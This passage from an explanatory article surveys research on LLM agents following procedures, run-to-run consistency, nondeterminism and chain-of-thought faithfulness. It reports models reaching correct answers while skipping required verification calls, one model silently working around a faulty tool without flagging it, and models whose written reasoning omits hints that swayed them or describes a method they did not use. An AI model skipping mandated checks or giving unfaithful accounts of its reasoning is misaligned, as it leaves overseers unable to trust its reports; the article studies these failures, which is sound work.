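The researchers then simplified some of the tasks to see which errors disappeared. In one scenario, the model had to work out how long a customer had waited for a reply. Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time on the full task and 90% of the time when given only that question. In another, customers answered sales pitches sarcastically ("Haha, yeah, right. Sounds amazing."), and accuracy levelled off at around 70% however much the researchers simplified the task. A shop could avoid the first kind of error by having code compare the times,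 as it can with the dates at node A. Recognizing sarcasm is closer to the task at node B, where shortening the procedure may not help much.

The version that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) published in July 2026 adds 3,422 subtasks. It still reports that nearly all leading models struggle.

### Benchmarks that score the path

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into checks that code can apply to an agent's tool calls. One example is a manual for buying office hardware. If a monitor is in stock, the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor, and must never create a purchase order. Code can check the record of a run against both rules.

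A language model writes these checks, so they may be wrong. To catch mistakes, the system has the model separately write a formal description of the manual's rules. A logic solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then looks for disagreements between the checks and the description.

1. The solver searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes the checks but breaks the rules. For example, the checks may allow an agent to assign someone to fetch a monitor that is out of stock.
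2. If it finds one, a language model decides whether the rules or the checks are at fault and proposes a correction. Code applies the correction, and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds.
3. The solver then searches for sequences that the rules allow but a single check rejects. The model decides whether to remove that check.

This process is strict, and only 285 of the 703 generated test cases made it into the benchmark, which covers six domains. However, the solver checks only that the checks and the rules agree, so it would miss a mistake that appears in both. Anand and colleagues read all the automatically accepted cases and found no such mistake, though they removed a few cases for other reasons.

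They ran six models, including the open-weight Qwen3.6, five times on every task. None had very high compliance. In 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent never made a call the check required. Weaker models also tended to change a record before looking anything up, which in the returns example would mean issuing the refund before reading the delivery date.

A medical benchmark allows a more direct comparison of paths and outcomes. For *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,274 clinical guidelines in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree and invented a patient case for every path through it, 42,353 cases in all. The test covered 16 models and 7,458 of these cases, with the relevant guideline in each prompt.

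To score a path, another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, rates how well each of the tested model's steps matches each step of the reference path. A program then pairs up the steps of the two paths in order, at the lowest total cost. The path cost is the average over the K pairs,

path cost = (1/K) Σ_k D_k

where D_k is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no match. For example, suppose the reference path in the returns procedure is A, B, C, and a model goes straight from A to C. The A's match and the C's match, but B has to pair with a step that doesn't match it. The path cost is 1/3, or 33%.

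In one version of the test, the model reads a summary of the case and writes out its steps and decision. In the other, it has to question a simulated patient, and its questions count as the path.

| Model | Path cost, summary | Correct, summary | Path cost, dialogue | Correct, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
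| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% |

With summaries, GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely, but Qwen3-235B reached the right decision more often. GPT-5.4's lead may be partly because related OpenAI models wrote the reference paths and judged the steps. Models trained specifically for medicine had no consistent advantage.

Dialogue was much harder. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model there, sometimes reached the right decision after skipping steps, reversing their order and asking redundant questions. A high path cost doesn't always mean unsafe care, since a doctor may have good reasons to ask questions in another order. To check the measure, two people compared 200 pairs of paths with the reference. Their judgements agreed with the measure 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, but they judged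 only similarity to the reference, not the quality of care.

These were the newest closed models in any of the four benchmarks' published tests. The newest in *SOP-Bench* was Claude Opus 4.5, and the 2025 tests for *SOP-Maze* included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Companies have released newer models since, so the success rates may be out of date.

### The whole procedure or one step at a time

In July and August 2026, Schabert and Peters ran four more recent open-weight models on *SOP-Bench*: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. They compared putting the whole procedure in the prompt with having their server send the same procedure one step at a time.

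The study covers 15,475 runs in 13 domains, with one procedure per domain. The main results leave out one domain, video annotation, because it branches too widely for the study's measure of adherence. A run is adherent if the model called at least half of the tools expected for that task. A correct answer is grounded if it comes from an adherent run and ungrounded otherwise.

In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for models given the whole procedure in the prompt and the second is for models given one step at a time.

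| Model | Adherent runs | Ungrounded answers, share of runs | Grounded answers, share of runs | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

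Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers nearly disappeared. Ministral's grounded answers rose by 6.5 points, but its ungrounded answers fell by 4.2, so its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The three larger models got significantly fewer answers right overall.

Schabert and Peters also measured path consistency, the share of adherent runs in a domain that used the most common sequence of tool calls. It rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. The smaller gains for Ministral (53% to 58%) and Kimi (74% to 79%) could be chance. In the procedure for dangerous goods, GLM went from six distinct sequences to one. But Ministral used a larger number of distinct sequences overall than before, even though it followed the procedures more often.

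Low path consistency can be legitimate, because different complaints should follow different branches. Each model handled each task only once per method, so path consistency compares runs on different cases and does not measure whether the same customer would get the same treatment twice.

Working one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mainly because the software resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. Storing the computation for the repeated text would reduce the extra cost. Kimi's average time per case rose from 37 to 81 seconds. Ministral still cost only about one cent per case, roughly half of what Kimi cost with the whole procedure in its prompt. But Kimi gave far more grounded answers, so using Ministral to save money would make sense only where errors do little harm.

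### Correct answers without the checks

Ungrounded answers were most common in the bank-style identity checks called "Know Your Business". The 31% to 49% reported for these checks comes from the counts below, which are out of 90 tasks for each model and method.

| Model | Prompt: correct | Of which ungrounded | One step at a time: correct | Of which ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
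| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Working one step at a time raised Kimi's grounded answers from 37 to 54, so it carried out more of the checks and still reached the right answer. DeepSeek's grounded answers hardly changed, going from 37 to 35, but it lost its 36 ungrounded answers, so its overall accuracy fell from 81% to 39%.

A bank could not rely on either version of DeepSeek. The first leaves out most of the required checks in half of the decisions it gets right, and the second makes the checks but still gets most of the cases wrong.

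More detailed instructions may make shortcuts easier. Before the main study, Schabert and Peters had rewritten the procedures with explicit requirements ("MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY"), exact tool names, numerical thresholds and rules for unusual cases. In a separate test with DeepSeek, the rewriting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 82.6%, a much larger change than any overall effect of working one step at a time. But the share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. Given the thresholds, the model could sometimes infer the result from the task's details without calling the tools.

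### What counts as following the procedure?

The adherence figures depend on how Schabert and Peters define coverage:

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

Here C is the set of tools the model called and N is the set it was expected to call. A run is adherent if coverage is at least 0.5.

If the returns procedure had three tools, one for each node, a model could check the date and the price, then send the battery case to human review without assessing the complaint. Its coverage would be 2/3, so the run would count as adherent and the answer as grounded, even though the model skipped the only question that needs judgement. Coverage also ignores the order of the calls, the details the model entered, and whether it used the results, so a model could look up another customer's order and still get full coverage.

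The paper's introduction describes ungrounded answers as those the model gave without using any of the prescribed verification tools. But the measure counts any correct answer as ungrounded if the run used fewer than half of the expected tools. Some of the answers counted as ungrounded in the identity-check domain may therefore have come after one or two real checks.

A stricter definition of adherence changes the result for two of the models. If a run must include every expected tool, working one step at a time lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. This comparison favors the prompt version, because for two branching procedures the researchers took the expected tools from correct runs with the procedure in the prompt. When they took them from correct step-by-step runs instead, the prompt version scored lower by a similar margin. *SOP-Bench* does not list which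 tools each task requires, so the study could not determine which version led to better adherence. Ungrounded answers fell for Ministral under every definition the researchers tried, but for the larger models the result depended on the definition.

Part of the improvement also follows from the design, because a model that sees only the current step has fewer chances to skip to the end. But the server relies on the model's own report that it finished a step, which can be wrong. A few ungrounded answers remained, which shows that the design enforces the order of the instructions but doesn't guarantee that the model carries them out.

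Some of the preparation favoured the step-by-step version. Schabert and Peters used its records to find and correct errors in the procedures for four domains, using the same tasks as in the later evaluation. They made no similar corrections based on the prompt version's conversations. The step-by-step version also included extra instructions, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. The results therefore can't separate the effect of hiding later steps from the effects of shorter instructions and this extra guidance. Schabert and Peters suggest a test that would help, in which the model sees one step at a time but can ask for any other.

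Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to the four models, and Amazon researchers built *SOP-Bench*. The paper reports the losses in accuracy and most of these weaknesses, but an independent replication would make its results more convincing.

### What a model loses when it sees only one step

The results differed greatly between procedures. Working one step at a time helped most where models had been ignoring the procedure. In traffic spoofing, a fraud-detection domain, DeepSeek's share of grounded answers rose from 9% to 68%, and the average gain across the four models was 39.8 points. Models often did worse with this method on branching procedures. The share of grounded answers fell by an average of 21.6 points in video classification and 14 points in the harder of two procedures for detecting referral abuse.

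Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. Suppose the shop adds a fourth question at the end of its procedure, asking whether the manufacturer has recalled the product. If it has, the case goes to human review regardless of the product's age or price. If a customer returns a recalled heater after 40 days, a model given only node A will refuse the return before it reaches the new rule. With the whole procedure in its prompt, the model might detect the conflict and send the case to review.

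The error here is in the procedure, and a person could fix it by moving the recall question to the top. In the study's pilot runs, a customer-service procedure similarly listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for marking it as resolved, so models escalated cases that needed no further action. Accuracy was 14 points lower when models followed the procedure one step at a time than when they had the whole procedure in the prompt. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and another AI agent reordered the rules within a minute. The gap then shrank to 4 points.

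A capable model that sees the whole procedure can sometimes work around a badly written rule, but it can also work around a good one. When it sees only one step, it applies both kinds of rule more often. The shop then has to find the bad rules itself, though the step records make them easier to locate.

The same problem can arise when a tool is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a procedure for inspecting warehouse packages because its barcode tool gave the wrong result in 62 of 150 test cases. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was odd or even. A model that trusted the tool could get at most 58.7% of the cases right. DeepSeek got 45% right when it worked one step at a time, and its records showed that it had followed the procedure in every run. With the procedure in its prompt, it got 57% right by ignoring the tool and reading the correct value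 from the task's data.

A sensible warehouse employee might also have ignored the broken tool, but would have reported it. DeepSeek's higher score did not reveal the fault, which was found through the records of the runs that had followed the procedure and failed.

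## Does a fixed structure make answers consistent?

A fixed procedure guarantees that every run has the same questions and branches available, but the model may still answer those questions differently from one run to the next. Schabert and Peters measured path consistency, but their results can't show whether this happens, because no model handled the same case twice with the same method.

### Two runs through the same tree

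Suppose the shop extends its procedure to ask three questions that need judgement about every case: whether the item is faulty, whether the customer caused the fault, and whether the fault is dangerous. Suppose also that, for any particular case, the model gives its usual answer to each question 90% of the time, independently of its answers to the others.

Two runs agree at a node if both give the usual answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both give the unusual one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The chance that they agree at all three nodes, and so share a path, is

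(0.81 + 0.01)³ ≈ 0.55

Almost half of all pairs of runs would therefore differ somewhere. Fewer pairs would differ in their final decision, because different paths can lead to the same decision.

The shop could sample each node five times and take the majority answer. The majority is the usual answer 99.1% of the time, which raises the chance of a shared path to about 95%.

| Judgement nodes | One sample per node | Majority of five |
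|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 55% | 95% |
| 10 | 14% | 84% |

With three nodes, this takes 15 calls to the model instead of 3.

Voting also makes a wrong answer more likely when the model usually gives that answer, as with the battery complaint earlier. If the model misreads a customer's message 90% of the time, a majority vote over five runs is right only about one time in 117. If the customer appealed and the shop ran the case again the same way, she would almost certainly get the same wrong answer.

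The shop could also record the vote count and, for example, send every 3–2 split to a person. Such a split occurs 8% of the time when the model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs, and 58% of the time when it does so in 60% of runs. The rule would therefore catch many of the close calls while sending few of the clear cases for review. It would rarely catch the message that the model misreads 90% of the time.

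### When voting changes nothing

The calculation assumes that the 90% applies to every case, but it could be an average over two groups. The model might give the same answer on every run for 80% of customers and be evenly split between two answers for the other 20%. Two runs would then agree at a node 90% of the time, but taking the majority of five runs would not improve consistency, because both answers would still be equally likely for the second group.

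Alternatively, the disagreements at every node may come from the same customers, perhaps because their messages are vague. Two runs would then take the same path through three nodes in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 82.5% of cases, with or without voting. To find out which situation it is in, the shop has to run the same cases repeatedly and see where the runs disagree.

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) had each of seven models answer 975 questions three times at temperature 0.7. Two answers to the same question matched 78% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent model, and 49% of the time for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

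Two answers from LLaMA-3.1-70B to the same yes-or-no question in StrategyQA matched only 28.7% of the time. Şenol and colleagues attribute this to the model changing its judgement between runs, but that can explain only part of the result. If every answer were yes or no, at least two of any three would match, so the score could not fall below 33%. Some responses must therefore have contained no clear yes or no for the scoring program to find. A controller that rejects anything except "yes", "no" or "unknown" would remove these unclear responses, but the model could still change its judgement between runs.

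### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero may not produce the same answer each time on a shared server, as the 80 different texts about Richard Feynman showed. This is because the order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests are in the batch.

The order of addition matters because computers round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

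Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying order in language models to changes in other customers' requests, which no single customer can see or control. It rejects the common explanation that a chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs.

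Ordinary software may split a sum of 1,000 numbers among several cores, using more or fewer parts depending on how busy the server is. The lab's routines fix the size of each part, so the sum always has three parts of 256 numbers and one of 232.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences can affect accuracy. They ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition across the setups. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 is less precise. FP32 uses 32 bits.

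| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Nine points is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems, but anyone comparing two methods could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

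Reasoning models varied most, because they write long chains and their top two tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which small numerical drifts pass from layer to layer and token to token until they change the output.

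Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but does all the arithmetic in 32. This makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy at 32-bit precision (FP32) still varied by up to 0.23 points, and Yuan and colleagues say that higher precision offers no theoretical guarantee. Fixing the order of addition does provide a guarantee, but only on the same hardware and software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines training the model so that its top two scores are less often close together, which would also make flips rarer without ruling them out.

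Short answers at the nodes should help, because a model that writes only "yes" or "no" has few chances to diverge. Answers are most likely to change in close cases, like the seaweed calcium listing that SemTree's judge placed under the exception for children with a probability of 0.51. A shift of a few points, as in the "know" and "have" example, would reverse that answer. If the model reasons at length before answering, a different word early on can lead to a different argument, although the reasoning may also make the answer more accurate.

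### Stored answers and new models

The shop can also store the model's answers and reuse them. Gao and colleagues have SemTree store the judge's answers under the full text of each question, so a reworded question triggers a new judgement, while an unchanged one can reuse the old answer. If the shop stores answers by question and message, the same question about the same message will get the same answer for as long as the records last. This guarantees repeatability, but wrong answers will be repeated too. It also doesn't ensure that another customer who describes the same fault in different words will get the same answer.

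The problem returns when the model is updated. The shop could keep the old answers for old cases, but two customers with identical complaints might get different decisions because one complained before the update. If it discards the old answers, it may be unable to repeat earlier decisions. SemTree rebuilds the whole tree when the judge model changes, because a tree fitted to one model's answers can work badly with another's.

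If an update turns 30 refunds into refusals and 30 refusals into refunds, the refund rate stays the same, but 60 customers get a different decision. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task, using paired statistical tests that can detect which tasks became more or less reliable. A shop could do the same by rerunning a fixed set of old cases after every update.

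### Succeeding every time

Customer service needs an agent that handles a request properly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the researchers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

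C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Suppose an agent handles the battery return correctly in four out of five runs. Of the 10 pairs of runs, 6 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Since one run failed, pass^5 is 0. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and here pass@2 is 100%. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but the shop's customer gets only one attempt.

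Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80%, while one that solves each task 80% of the time has a pass^8 of about 17%.

In the original test, simulated customers asked an agent to return goods, change orders and so on. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes or never on others. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt rate, which would give GPT-4o a score of about 0.41.

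These figures reflect some sensitivity to wording as well as variation between repeated runs, because a second language model played the customer and phrased the request differently each time. The test checks the final state of the database and the information given to the customer, but not every step in between. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass even if it issued a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

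Newer models do much better, although part of the gain comes from their higher average success rate. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 5.3 points more bugs on average than Claude Opus 4.5, and its pass^5 was 11.9 points higher. If a model's success rate on every task rose from 80% to 85.3%, that alone would raise its pass^5 by about 12 points.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a top score of 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, on a banking test from the τ-bench family. If that score is the average success rate of single attempts, pass^5 (the chance of solving a task in all five of five attempts) could be anywhere from 3.6%, if every task has the same chance of success, to 51.3%, if the model always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest.

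### Consistent success and consistent failure

Since pass^k counts only successes, it can't distinguish an erratic agent from one that always fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that can. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

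The study covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task and a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it. The tasks were open-ended research tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Outcome consistency was still low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, and this difference in order is the part of the variation that an enforced sequence can remove.

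Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. This measure also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but note that the two tests also differ in difficulty. They used one agent design for each test, so they could not isolate the effect of structure.

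Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, while Şenol and colleagues found that consistency rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.93). These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies measured consistency differently. Şenol and colleagues compared the answers themselves, and a weak model's wrong answers often differ from one another. Rabanser and colleagues recorded only success or failure, so an agent that failed a task in five different ways would count as perfectly consistent.

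On Princeton's *Benchmark*, an online leaderboard for the 26 airline tasks, the least accurate of the 13 agents solved 32.1% of tasks but had the second-highest outcome consistency, at 0.69. An agent that solved 78.5% had a consistency of only 0.50. Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected an error in an early description of this measure, so the exact values may have changed.

### The same request in other words

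A customer may write "barely lasts an hour", "dies after about an hour" or "I get sixty minutes at most" to mean the same thing. To test the effect of such variation, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Models differed considerably in how well they handled the paraphrases, and many handled technical faults, such as a tool timing out, better. They were also fairly insensitive to changes in data format, such as reordered fields or different date styles.

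Their score divides an agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Scores on the Princeton leaderboard range from 0.74 to 1.00. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An agent that solves three tasks only in their original wording and three others only when reworded can still get a perfect score, though a shop that cares about equal treatment would want to count all six changes.

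Şenol and colleagues took only questions that a model had answered correctly and reworded each in three ways, by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, and translating the question into French and back. DeepSeek-V3 stayed correct 92.7% of the time and Phi-2 60.9%. These figures probably understate robustness, because they counted a failure whenever the software could not produce a usable rewording, and because at temperature 0.7 some answers would have changed even without a rewording.

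Neither study ran the same model with and without a structured procedure, so they don't show whether structure reduces this sensitivity. It should help with the shop's side of the conversation, because if a controller always sends the same question at node B, the wording of the instructions cannot vary between customers. The shop's choice of wording still matters, since a poorly phrased question will affect every case in the same way. Şenol and colleagues cite work by Bogavelli and colleagues in which format changes to the prompt alone shifted performance by up to 40% in business settings.

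The shop cannot control how customers word their complaints. Wording may affect the decision less if the model extracts the battery life and code does the comparison, because all three complaints above should yield "one hour". If a message gives no number, such as "the battery is hopeless", the model has to judge it or ask for more information. The shop could measure the effect of wording by writing several versions of each old complaint and counting how often the decision changes.

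### Answers that do not contradict each other

A procedure does not stop a model from contradicting itself, because each node normally answers its own question and nothing compares the answers afterwards. Two methods from 2022 add that comparison.

Maieutic prompting, by Jaehun Jung and colleagues, takes its name from Socrates' habit of drawing out what people believe by questioning them. To test a statement, the program works as follows:

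1. Ask the model to explain why the statement is true, and separately why it is false.
2. Treat each explanation as a new statement and ask for explanations of it in the same way, which produces a tree.
3. Check whether the model's view of each explanation survives negation. If it accepts both "a healthy battery lasts longer than an hour" and the opposite, that explanation is unreliable. Remove branches that do not lead to a reliable one.
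4. Give each remaining statement a weight based on the model's confidence, and use a second model to detect which statements support or contradict each other.
5. Have a solver choose which statements to treat as true so that the total weight of the satisfied conditions is as large as possible.

The last step is a weighted MaxSAT problem, and solvers for these problems existed long before language models. ConCoRD, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues, uses the same kind of solver to reconcile a model's answers to several questions. The model generates candidate answers with probabilities, and a natural language inference model estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The solver then picks the best combination of answers. Neither model needs further training.

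This example uses invented numbers and a simplified scoring rule. When asked each question separately, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for "Is the battery defective?" and 0.70 for "Does the product work as described?" The two "yes" answers contradict each other, so the rule applies a penalty of 0.90.

| Defective? | Works as described? | Sum of probabilities | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
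| Yes | Yes | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| No | No | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The solver chooses "not defective" and "works as described". If the battery is defective, the solver has made the model's two answers consistent by changing the correct one, so both are now wrong.

More evidence can reverse the result. Suppose the model is 95% sure of a third statement, that the listing promises ten hours of battery life and this battery lasts one. This statement contradicts "works as described", again with a penalty of 0.90. The best combination is now that the battery is defective, the product does not work as described, and the third statement is true. It totals 1.85, and the best alternative totals 1.65. The method helps when the model is more confident in its correct judgments than in its incorrect ones.

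The solver is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring combination of answers, but that combination may still contain a contradiction. If the model had been 99% sure of both original answers and the penalty for contradicting itself had been only 0.50, keeping both would have scored 1.48 and changing one would have scored 1.00. A designer can forbid contradictions outright, but even then the solver can avoid only those that the inference model has detected.

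Inference models are far from perfect at detecting contradictions. Şenol and colleagues cite a study by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues in which these models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements. Şenol and colleagues also used an inference model to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in the seven models' reasoning. The resulting coherence score had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.08). Phi-2 had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy (42.6%) of the seven. This may be partly because the scoring rule gives a one-sentence answer full marks, as it has no second sentence to contradict.

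## Does the recorded reasoning explain the answer?

Suppose the shop runs the battery case with a controller and keeps the whole trace, which has a row for each node.

| Node | Input | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivered 28 days ago | Within 30 days | Node B |
| B | "Barely lasts an hour" | Faulty | Node C |
| C | Price 240 | Over 200 | Human review |

At node B, the model also wrote a reason: "An hour is well below the normal battery life for this product."

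The shop's own code wrote the table. If that code works as intended, the table accurately records how the case moved through the procedure. The controller went to node C because the model returned "faulty". But the model wrote the reason, and nothing in the design ensures that this reason matches what caused the model to write "faulty".

Tree search produces the same two kinds of record. In the Game of 24, the log can show that the controller dropped the state 10, 13, 13 because the evaluator labelled it "impossible". Even if the evaluator added a correct comment about the arithmetic, the log can't show that the arithmetic led to the label.

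Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for reasoning that explains an answer. Applied to node B, they are:

- **Sufficiency.** Someone who read only the reason could tell that the answer was "faulty".
- **Completeness.** Given the reason, the customer's message adds nothing that helps predict the model's answer. If her angry tone also made "faulty" more likely, the reason is incomplete.
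- **Necessity.** Changing the reason would change the answer.

A reader can judge from a single trace whether a reason is sufficient, and the battery reason clearly is. It is much harder to judge from the trace whether a reason is complete, because the reader would have to know what it left out. To test whether a reason is necessary, someone has to change it and see what the model does.

### Hints that the model does not mention

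*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two 2023 studies that shaped this research. Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

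Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains of thought short, removed steps and inserted mistakes. In some cases the model still gave the correct answer after a mistaken step, so it can't have been relying on that step as written.

Those models are out of date, but newer ones also leave out of their reasoning things that influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

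These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

A model can also describe a method it did not use. Barez and colleagues cite Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and gives 95, so checking the explanation for errors would not reveal the mismatch.

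### Editing a rubric to see whether the grade changes

Free-form reasoning is hard to test because it is often unclear what answer an edited paragraph should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using four benchmarks where the model first writes a structure, such as a grading rubric, and a fixed rule then determines the answer. Each edit to the structure therefore implies only one correct new answer.

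They tested 12 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The model reads the input and writes a structure and an answer.
2. If the structure is wrong, the researchers replace it with the correct one. If it is right, they put an error into it.
3. The model sees the original input again, followed by the edited structure as though it had written that structure itself. It writes only the final answer.
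4. Code works out the answer that the edited structure implies and compares the two.

One CRUXEval example uses a function that adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For the input 3, the model's trace correctly gives y = 4, and its answer is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7. A model that works from the trace should now answer 14, while one that goes back to the code will answer 8 again.

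The first of the study's two main measures asks whether the model's answer matches its own structure before any edit:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ_i 1[C(m_i) = y_i]

Here m_i is the structure the model wrote for case i, y_i is its answer, C is the fixed rule, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The second measure requires a match after the edit as well, with stars marking the edited structure and the new answer:

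F_Strong = (1/N) Σ_i 1[C(m_i) = y_i and C(m_i*) = y_i*]

The difference between the two is the share of cases where the answer matched the original structure but not the edited one. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Benchmark | What the model writes first | What the researchers edit | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | A rubric of true-or-false items | Items | 63% | 46% |
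| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Answers | 70% | 46% |
| TabFact (checking claims against a table) | A query | Columns or operators | 29% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | A trace of the program's variables | A value | 46% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks, or 18 to 24 when all 12 models are included. On CRUXEval, about half of the answers that had matched the trace stopped matching it after the edit. The gap on TabFact is small mainly because the models' answers seldom matched their own queries to begin with.

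Models seem to rely least on a structure when they can do the task without it. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model on CRUXEval, and its answers matched its traces 74% of the time, but its F_Strong was only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong coding models compute the output directly from the program. In RiceChem, by contrast, a grader has to add up the rubric items to get the grade, and the strongest models had gaps of only about 6 to 13 points.

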